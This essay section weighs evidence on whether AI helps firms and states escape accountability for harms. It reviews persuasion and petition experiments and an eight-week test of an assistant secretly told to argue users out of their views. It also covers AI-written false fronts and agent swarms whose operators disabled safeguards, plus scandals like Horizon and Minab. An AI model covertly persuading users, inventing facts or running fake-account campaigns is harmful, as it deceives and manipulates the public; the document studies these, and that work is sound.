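In these experiments, tailoring arguments to each person made AI only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear this use of it. Giving models details such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their initial opinion added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point.

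Telling models to supply facts and evidence made them more persuasive but less accurate. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when it argued from information and 78 per cent otherwise. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

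This matters for disputes about harm because true statements are often enough to confuse the public about what caused a harm, as when cigarette companies pointed to the many possible causes of lung cancer. In one conversation, a model could give a worried resident twenty accurate facts about viruses, alcohol and liver disease, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

A firm would not need the cooperation of a leading developer either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small downloadable version of Meta's Llama and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Refusals that a large company builds into its own models would not stop anyone using such a system.

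### Getting people to act

Accountability often depends on people acting, for example by complaining, testifying or turning up at a meeting. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that measured actions as well as opinions. A model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked with a model about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

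In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which tested eight strategies for getting people to act, it raised the share by 19.7 points. Participants also gave somewhat more money to the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means the two effects are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance. Arguing from facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for collecting signatures.

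These correlations rest on few comparisons, and all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. This supports the same conclusion, that changing minds and getting sympathisers to act may well be separate tasks.

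If so, AI might do more for the victims of a harm than for whoever caused it. In a town where most residents already blame the firm, campaigners could use a model to persuade them to sign a petition. The firm could do the same with its own sympathisers, such as employees who fear for their jobs, and a council that received two large petitions might order another review before acting. However, these experiments didn't test whether AI could talk people out of signing something they were inclined to sign, which is closer to what a firm seeking delay would want. Signing a petition is also easier and less risky than giving evidence against an employer.

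### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like the commercial ones, with web search and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

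One group kept using the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. A second group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. This is stealth persuasion, or arguing for a view during conversations about other things without saying so. The third group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, as in a typical persuasion experiment.

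Velez and colleagues report the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average and let researchers compare results from different scales. On the five-point scale used here, one standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the answers follow a bell curve, the larger shift would move a person from the exact middle of the population to a position beyond 64 per cent of it, and the smaller shift would move that person just past 51 per cent.

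The gap is as wide if the answers are treated as votes. On one question, whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21 per cent of the electorate and the stealth persuasion 1 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The main obstacle was getting the argument in front of people. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is relevant to many everyday subjects, including jobs, money and the effects of AI, and they expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the argument. After five weeks only a third had, because most people were asking the assistant about other things. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and it came up in only about 3.4 per cent of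 the group's conversations.

Reach is only part of the explanation, however. The researchers estimated that the effect on people who met the argument because they were in the stealth group was only twice the average for the whole group. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but were no more persuaded by it. The mentions were probably too brief. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation.

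| What participants experienced | Average shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the stealth assistant, whole group | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for those who met the argument | 0.068 |
| A conversation about social media, at the researchers' request, with an assistant told to favour it | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The social media result comes from a side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. About 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later.

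That side experiment resembles the case of a concealed harm more closely than the main one does. Few people discuss basic income unprompted, but a woman whose liver is failing will ask her assistant about her illness. If the assistant favours the firm, she will get a slanted answer when she asks. The firm would therefore have no trouble reaching people who have begun to suspect something, but her healthy neighbours, whose votes might decide whether the county pays for tests, would be about as hard to reach as the participants were.

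People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than others to think that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not actually use it less during the eight weeks. If the assistant had argued harder, people would probably have noticed sooner, as they did with Grok. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect when a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same questions.

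Persuasion was easier in this experiment than it would normally be, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and few Americans have firm opinions about basic income. It was also harder in some ways, because participants knew they were in a study, the instructions to the assistant were mild, and no one had trained the models to persuade. A determined company could train a model to do so, or rely on the slower influence of slanted training text, which the experiment also didn't test.

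Newer models seem no less persuasive in open conversation than older ones. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, in which models from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In Velez and colleagues' own test on a separate online sample, one conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 moved it by 0.815. A more persuasive model would still have to get people to talk to it before it could change their opinions this way.

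### False journalists and a false think tank

Influence operations are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. One way they get around the difficulty of reaching an audience is to place their stories where people already look. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that did this, whose accounts the company had closed.

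The first, which OpenAI attributes to Russian actors and calls "Dark Clark", ran a supposed think tank in Latin America named the Social Research Center, with an invented director, Mia Clark. Most of its output aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also took part in local politics. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

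The second campaign was Iranian, and OpenAI thinks a commercial contractor may have run it. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used AI to write articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian group would have struggled a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would print.

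OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Few have scored above 2, but it gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. It also found that stories planted in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

These ratings measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it. The Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. An official denial proves that a rumour reached the government, but the government might have responded just as quickly if nobody else had taken the rumour seriously. The Russian group's highest-profile success passed through several intermediaries. The group says it impersonated an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Polish outlet reported on one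 event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. The politician may already have been inclined to support such a ban.

The group's own reports are unreliable evidence of its influence because its members sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. People who work on influence campaigns have a reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors.

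Both campaigns are relevant to how many people a deception needs. OpenAI found no sign that the think tank's Latin American employees knew they were working for Russians, and if they didn't know, they couldn't have leaked it. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports that described wages, hiring and firing, and this left a record with an American company. Linvill says this shortcut helped get them caught. They might have avoided leaving that record by running a downloaded model on their own machines.

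Other false fronts have been less effective. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute listed real experts who had never agreed to join, and its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A respectable-looking institute can still help someone in a dispute about harm, even if the public never hears of it. The firm with the leaking tank could cite it in a letter to the health authority, and one official who took it seriously might be enough to delay a test.

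OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming new AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI calls the underlying debate legitimate, but it has a stake in it because it needs data centres. Foreign accounts can exaggerate a real grievance as well as invent one. Exposing them may then help the party accused of the harm, because that party can suggest that genuine complaints are foreign propaganda too.

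### Campaigns that agents run

In the false-front campaigns, people made the decisions and used AI as a writing tool. In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns that AI ran with little human involvement. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel built agents from downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. The article relies on American officials, most of them unnamed, and on security researchers, and it describes the campaigns as crude.

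Some researchers expect such campaigns to develop into "swarms" of AI agents that could fake a consensus. Older fake accounts often repeated the same sentences, which made them easy to spot. Agents built on language models can each keep a consistent character, remember earlier exchanges, and adjust when an argument fails. A swarm could therefore look like many unconnected people who had reached the same conclusion. This would exploit people's reasonable tendency to give more weight to an opinion that many others seem to have formed independently.

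False accounts might discourage people from pressing for an inquiry without changing anyone's opinion of the harm. Suppose 200 people discuss the town's water on a local forum and 120 of them, or 60 per cent, want an inquiry. If 300 false accounts join and say that it is time to move on, supporters of an inquiry fall to 24 per cent of the apparent participants. Some of the 120 may conclude that they are a small minority and stay home from the council meeting.

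This would probably fail in a small town, where residents know each other and would wonder who the 300 newcomers were. It is more plausible when the victims are scattered. Ten thousand people across a country might take a drug with a rare side effect, and most could find out what the others think only online. Even then, platforms could catch the accounts. Readers who learn that swarms exist may also stop trusting apparent majorities, which would protect them from false majorities but make it harder for real victims to find each other.

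The public evidence that agents can change what people believe about a harm is much weaker than the evidence that they can post online. The campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe show that agents can create and run accounts, which is the part of an influence campaign that depends least on human psychology. This doesn't establish whether readers took the accounts for a real body of opinion.

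### A false story that chatbots repeated

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

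By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false accusation when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt argues that presenting the claim as an answer gave it an authority that a social media post lacks. She says it is unclear whether the group had targeted the chatbots or just benefited from them.

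Brandt attributes the error to a "data void", a gap that exists when people start asking about something before reliable sources have written about it. Search engines have had the same problem for years. Journalists fill the gap quickly when it concerns a prominent candidate two weeks before an election, but it could stay open much longer for a newly discovered harm. When the town's doctor has seen six patients and written one letter, the firm's own page may be the only thing online about solvent in the wells. A chatbot that relied on that page would mislead the people who had started to ask, even without secret instructions from its developer.

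Brandt's suggested remedy is for chatbots to point out when information is scarce or poorly sourced. That would suit slow harms as well as elections, because "nobody has tested the wells" is a true and useful answer. It is unknown how many voters believed the accusation against Talarico, as with most such episodes. People can watch a video for a few seconds without agreeing with it.

### Attention is easier to measure than belief

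Researchers can count an influence operation's posts, views and articles, but these counts are weak evidence of what people think. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report that generative AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns, rather than making them more sophisticated and deceptive as researchers had expected. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but says questions remain about whether they influence public opinion.

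That doubt is hard to resolve by studying real campaigns, because they have no control group. People who see a false story about Ukraine may differ from people who don't, and may already have disliked Ukraine. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random, but doing so creates conditions that rarely occur in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues came closest to combining random assignment with ordinary use, and they found the smallest effect.

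Some campaigns may not aim to persuade. According to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Linvill, his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren and others tested how well this works by tracking Storm-1516's fabricated stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches. A search shows that a story made someone curious, even if that person ends up rejecting it. Searches therefore measure distraction, the method of China's fabricated posts, better than an opinion survey would.

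### How much persuasion a delay needs

The evidence counts heavily against the idea that a firm could use AI to convince most of the public that its solvent is harmless. But someone who wants delay may only need to make people less certain, keep them occupied with something else, or persuade them that nobody else cares. The cigarette companies never convinced most Americans that smoking was safe, and they still put off the consequences for decades.

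The experiments are most informative about whether AI can make people less certain. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, so an average shift of 10 points could consist of many people becoming a little less sure. A resident whose belief that a firm is guilty moves from 80 to 70 still thinks it probably is. The experiments did not test whether such a person becomes willing to wait for another study. The later results on petitions are a reason not to assume so, since changes in opinion did not predict changes in action.

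Small shifts matter most when a decision is close. Suppose the council must open an inquiry if 500 residents sign a petition, and 600 are ready to sign. If the firm persuades one in five of them to wait for its own study, only 480 sign and there is no inquiry, although all 600 may still blame the firm. If 2,000 had been ready to sign, the same campaign would have left 1,600, and the council would still have had to open the inquiry. Velez and colleagues found that stealth persuasion had an effect of about one vote in a hundred, which they acknowledge would matter only in a very close vote.

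The experiments also had nobody argue against the model before participants answered the questions. In a real dispute, residents would also hear from the doctor, the local newspaper and each other, and campaigners could use the same models to argue back or correct false beliefs. The result would depend partly on who had more money and who spoke first, and the firm would always speak first about a harm that only it knew about.

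The experiments measured participants' own opinions and actions. They did not test whether AI could change what participants thought their neighbours believed, which is how faked indifference would work. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing people a discussion with or without added fake accounts, asking them to estimate how many others wanted an inquiry, and recording who then signed up to attend a meeting. Until someone does, the idea that swarms could silence a majority is plausible but unsupported, and the large effects of open conversation are not evidence for it.

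The participants were also members of the public, whereas the early steps of the correction chain usually depend on a few professionals. One official decides whether to sample the wells, and one laboratory decides which compound to look for. These professionals know more than the average voter and have procedures to follow, which should make them harder to mislead. But reading submissions is their job, so their attention is guaranteed, whereas the stealth assistant's main difficulty was getting people's attention.

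## Escaping the consequences of a harm that is already known

People who cause harm can escape punishment even after the harm becomes public, by letting the blame fall on a machine or its operator, claiming the evidence is fake, paying people to pose as supporters, or stopping the victims from organising. All of these methods predate AI, and several of the best-documented cases don't involve it.

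### The operator takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operators often take the blame even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

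One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the autopilot normally did it.

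American law deliberately puts pilots in this position. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that federal regulations make them legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, and that courts have consistently upheld this.

The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

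The driver had been looking at a phone, so she was not just a scapegoat. Elish's idea can still apply, because it requires only that operators take more of the blame than their control over the system justifies. That makes it hard to test, because people can disagree about how much blame an operator deserves.

### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, began to see shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain. The Post Office demanded the money from them and took many to court. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself.

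Two things made the accusations hard to answer. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of that evidence. Many sub-postmasters also say helpline staff told them that nobody else was having trouble. None of them could see that hundreds of others had shortfalls too.

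Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned it that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence had helped convict people, had known of faults in Horizon and failed to disclose them. Convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of this warning until 2020.

By then, 555 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates had sued the Post Office and forced it to hand over records of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but most of the others stood until May 2024, when Parliament passed an act quashing hundreds of them. A television drama had turned the affair into a national scandal that January. When a public inquiry reported in July 2025 that 13 people may have killed themselves because of the false shortfalls,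 nobody at the Post Office or Fujitsu had yet stood trial.

The Post Office Horizon scandal was misdirection on a large scale, and it lasted about twenty years without AI. Fujitsu at least kept a log of Horizon's errors, which a court could order it to produce. When a neural network makes a bad decision, there may be no faulty line of code to log, so an accused person could find it harder to prove that the machine was wrong. But jurors who have seen chatbots make mistakes may trust computers less than jurors did in 2005.

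### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system supplied by Palantir, to help choose targets.

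*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that President Trump blamed Iran for the strike well before the Pentagon had finished investigating. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, but his article summarises an investigation by Bloomberg. A French summary of the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, adds that some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. If so, people inside the government could have corrected the false account the public heard, though this does not show what Trump knew.

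Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so outsiders could not check these accounts against them.

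The later accounts could all be true. Maven could have recommended the school because of an out-of-date record, the software could have worked as designed, and a person could then have approved the strike. That would not settle who should answer for the deaths, which depends on who failed to update the record, who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians, and who decided how long a person should spend checking a target. A court or a congressional committee could put those questions to named officials, but it cannot question or punish Maven.

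The time allowed for checking matters especially. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One team approving 1,000 targets one at a time would have had about 86 seconds for each. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer, and planners may have checked many targets before the war. But if the final approval took only a minute or two, "a human made the decision" would be true and would also put the blame on someone who had little chance of catching the error. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer calls this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

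Blaming AI can be just as misleading. Erfan's headline does so, although his article also lists several human failures. He is a fierce critic of the administration and had no reason to protect it, but a simple headline about AI can still draw attention away from the officials who cut the staff.

The Pentagon also cannot easily defend itself by saying that AI makes targeting safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which rose after the system was introduced. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

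### Misdirection and honest confusion

A targeting system may involve one company that trains the model, another that builds it into a product, an agency that supplies the data, a commander who sets the rules and an officer who approves the result. Each may sincerely believe that the fault lies with one of the others. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, made harder because some of the companies' contracts and code are secret. As EPIC, a community of ethnographers who work in industry, summarises Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone, the blame may fall on the operator "accidentally or intentionally".

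Evidence of what people knew, and when, helps distinguish misdirection from honest confusion. A Post Office manager in 2001 who trusted the new computers and suspected the sub-postmasters may have been honestly wrong. Anyone who read the barrister's warning in 2013 and went on defending the old convictions had much less excuse. A case can therefore begin as confusion and become misdirection even if the organisation's public statements stay the same.

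An organisation's behaviour can also help show whether it is confused or misdirecting. A confused organisation has a reason to open its logs, because they might clear it. Misdirection becomes more likely if the organisation keeps its logs closed and changes its explanation whenever someone disproves the last one. Secrecy alone is weak evidence, since armies and companies keep many things secret out of habit.

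In a middle case, an organisation does not create the confusion but benefits from it and does nothing to end it. A buyer may accept a contract that prevents it from inspecting a supplier's model, then truthfully tell a court that it does not know why the model failed. Better records would end honest confusion, but they would help much less here unless somebody had the power to demand them.

### Fixing responsibility in advance

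Lawmakers can avoid much of this dispute by deciding beforehand who will be responsible for a system. Courts can often reach the same result with existing law. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

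Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach to self-driving cars. While an authorised car is driving itself, the company behind it is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving. If Arizona had had a similar law covering test cars in 2018, prosecutors would have had to look first at Uber.

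Assigning responsibility in advance works well if the chosen party controls the system, can pay, and is within reach of a court. The rule about pilots shows what happens when that party lacks control. So does Horizon, where the Post Office treated its contract with sub-postmasters as making them liable for almost any shortfall, although they were the people least able to find the fault. A law that puts all liability on the deployer, the party that puts a system to use, could do the same to a small clinic that buys a diagnostic tool it cannot test.

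Suing also fails when the deployer is a state at war. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which carried the automated air-defence system Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the families sued the US government and the companies that had built Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It held that American law bars suits over combat by the armed forces, and it extended that protection to the contractors. The government later paid the families $61.8 million in a settlement, without admitting liability. The same rule would probably block a suit by the families in Minab.

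Even a good liability rule only determines who pays for an accident. Preventing the next one still depends on finding the cause, and a company might pay every claim promptly but leave the defect in place if compensation costs less than an investigation.

### Calling real evidence fake

Once people know that AI can produce convincing fakes, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults to test whether it exists.

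Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then read one randomly assigned response. In some responses, the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by rallying supporters against opponents. In others, the politician apologised or said nothing. The researchers compared participants' support for the politician across these responses.

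All five experiments presented the scandals as text, to a total of 11,820 people. Calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician, and helped them more than apologising or keeping quiet. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a policy brief on the experiments, reports that the claim worked even on people from other parties. Two of the experiments also showed video of the same scandals to 3,467 people, and the claim was largely ineffective with them. Because the video sample was less than a third the size of the text sample, its estimates would be about 1.8 times as uncertain if both samples were split between groups in the same way, so the video tests could have missed a small effect.

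The result for video may not last. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was cheap to make, when most people still had good reason to believe what they saw. If viewers come to trust video no more than text, the excuse might work for both. But viewers could also tire of the excuse. Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that a fact-check could wipe out the gain, and that the false claims did not lower people's trust in the media generally.

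Approval in a survey also doesn't show that someone would escape consequences. A court can test a recording, call the person who made it and put the accused under oath. When a driver's family sued the carmaker Tesla over a fatal 2018 crash, they cited recorded statements by Elon Musk about how safe its driver-assistance system was. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, arguing that Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about what he had said. Tesla settled the following year. Dismissing real evidence as fake probably helps politicians more, because they can remain in office if enough of their supporters are unsure.

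Horizon makes it hard to propose a general rule about digital evidence. Courts convicted innocent sub-postmasters because they trusted false computer records. Presuming that every digital record is unreliable would have protected them, but it would also increase the liar's dividend, because anyone caught on a genuine recording could more easily dismiss it. Requiring whoever relies on a record to show where it came from and hand over the error logs would address both problems better.

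### Defenders for hire

In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence believed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had had an affair with a spy for China. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset, and a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in December that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. The allegation is contested and no harm has been proven, but the case shows how false supporters can join a real dispute.

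Within days of the report, dozens of social media accounts defended Huang. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* connects them to a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a group that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies, but the article links to archived copies of many of the posts. Most of the accounts posed as ordinary Americans, such as a nurse's aide or a pencil-sketch artist. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times about Nvidia, mostly to oppose limits on selling its chips to China. They insulted members of Congress from both parties and replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who favours the limits.

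There is good evidence that the accounts worked together. Six of them defended Huang in nearly the same words, and the network also promoted one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests a business with several clients. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. No one has proven who paid for the posts about Nvidia. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify their source. The content of the posts is poor evidence of who paid, since shareholders, chip dealers and foreign buyers would also gain from looser export rules.

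The posts do not show whether AI wrote them either. Their near-identical wording could come from people working from a script or from AI, since AI-assisted campaigns can be just as repetitive. In 2024 OpenAI found that the Israeli firm STOIC had used OpenAI's models to invent people and write comments for them. CyberScoop reports that a network traced largely to STOIC often used almost the same language from one post to the next. OpenAI could prove that STOIC had used AI because it could examine how its own models had been used.

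To find STOIC's client, The New York Times relied on documents and information from people involved in the operation. It linked the campaign to an Israeli government ministry, which denied any connection. Truthout reported that experts doubted the campaign had much effect. In 118 cases, fake accounts had shared an article with the comment "I gotta reevaluate my opinions due to this new information".

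Huang also had real defenders. *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement* (Pearl, 2026) describes an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and the heads of several technology companies, that demanded his return after he resigned. NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November and that President Trump claimed the credit. Given this support, the 400 anonymous accounts are unlikely to have made much difference, though false supporters would matter more to someone who had no real ones.

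Some real supporters may also be paid. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including some about Nvidia's sales to China. Most did not disclose any payment. It linked the posts to the marketing firm Urban Legend through tracking codes in the links, but again could not identify the clients in most cases. These influencers have real names and followers, so a platform that removes fake accounts would not remove them.

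### Stopping people from acting together

People who agree about who harmed them still have to organise before they can put pressure on anyone. Chinese censors concentrate on stopping people from organising, and some language models decline to help people organise. Surveillance works later, by identifying people who try to gather and frightening others away.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied police use of facial recognition in China. They combined government purchasing contracts with records of local unrest, which MIT News puts at 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. It was harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition seem to cause protests.

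Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police don't control. If facial recognition suppresses protest, weather that favours protest should increase unrest less in places that have already bought a lot of the technology. They found this pattern and concluded that the technology does suppress unrest. They also found that the companies with police contracts went on to develop more new products for both commercial and government customers, so police spending on suppressing protest helped to fund better AI.

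The estimate has two weaknesses. The unrest data come from news reports, so a place where the police also became better at silencing reporters would look calmer than it was. Places that bought facial recognition may have hired more police or bought other equipment at the same time, and the weather-based comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes. The result is therefore better evidence about the combined effect of modern policing methods than about facial recognition alone.

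Two episodes from 2022 show the use and the limits of such control. In April, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When customers travelled to the provincial capital in June to protest, their pandemic health apps, which everyone needed to move around, turned red although they were not infected. Officials had marked 1,317 depositors this way. The harm was public and the victims knew whom they blamed, but they could not board a train or leave a hotel. This caused outrage across the country, and the city punished five officials. In July about a thousand depositors gathered anyway. Guards beat some of them, but the authorities then began to repay the smaller deposits.

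In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the many cameras in the streets. Within two weeks the government had abandoned most of the restrictions, though it may already have been planning to relax them. Police then used phone records and, according to protesters, facial recognition to find people who had taken part. Surveillance of this kind may do little to stop a sudden, widespread protest, but it may help prevent the next one because police can visit people who joined the first.

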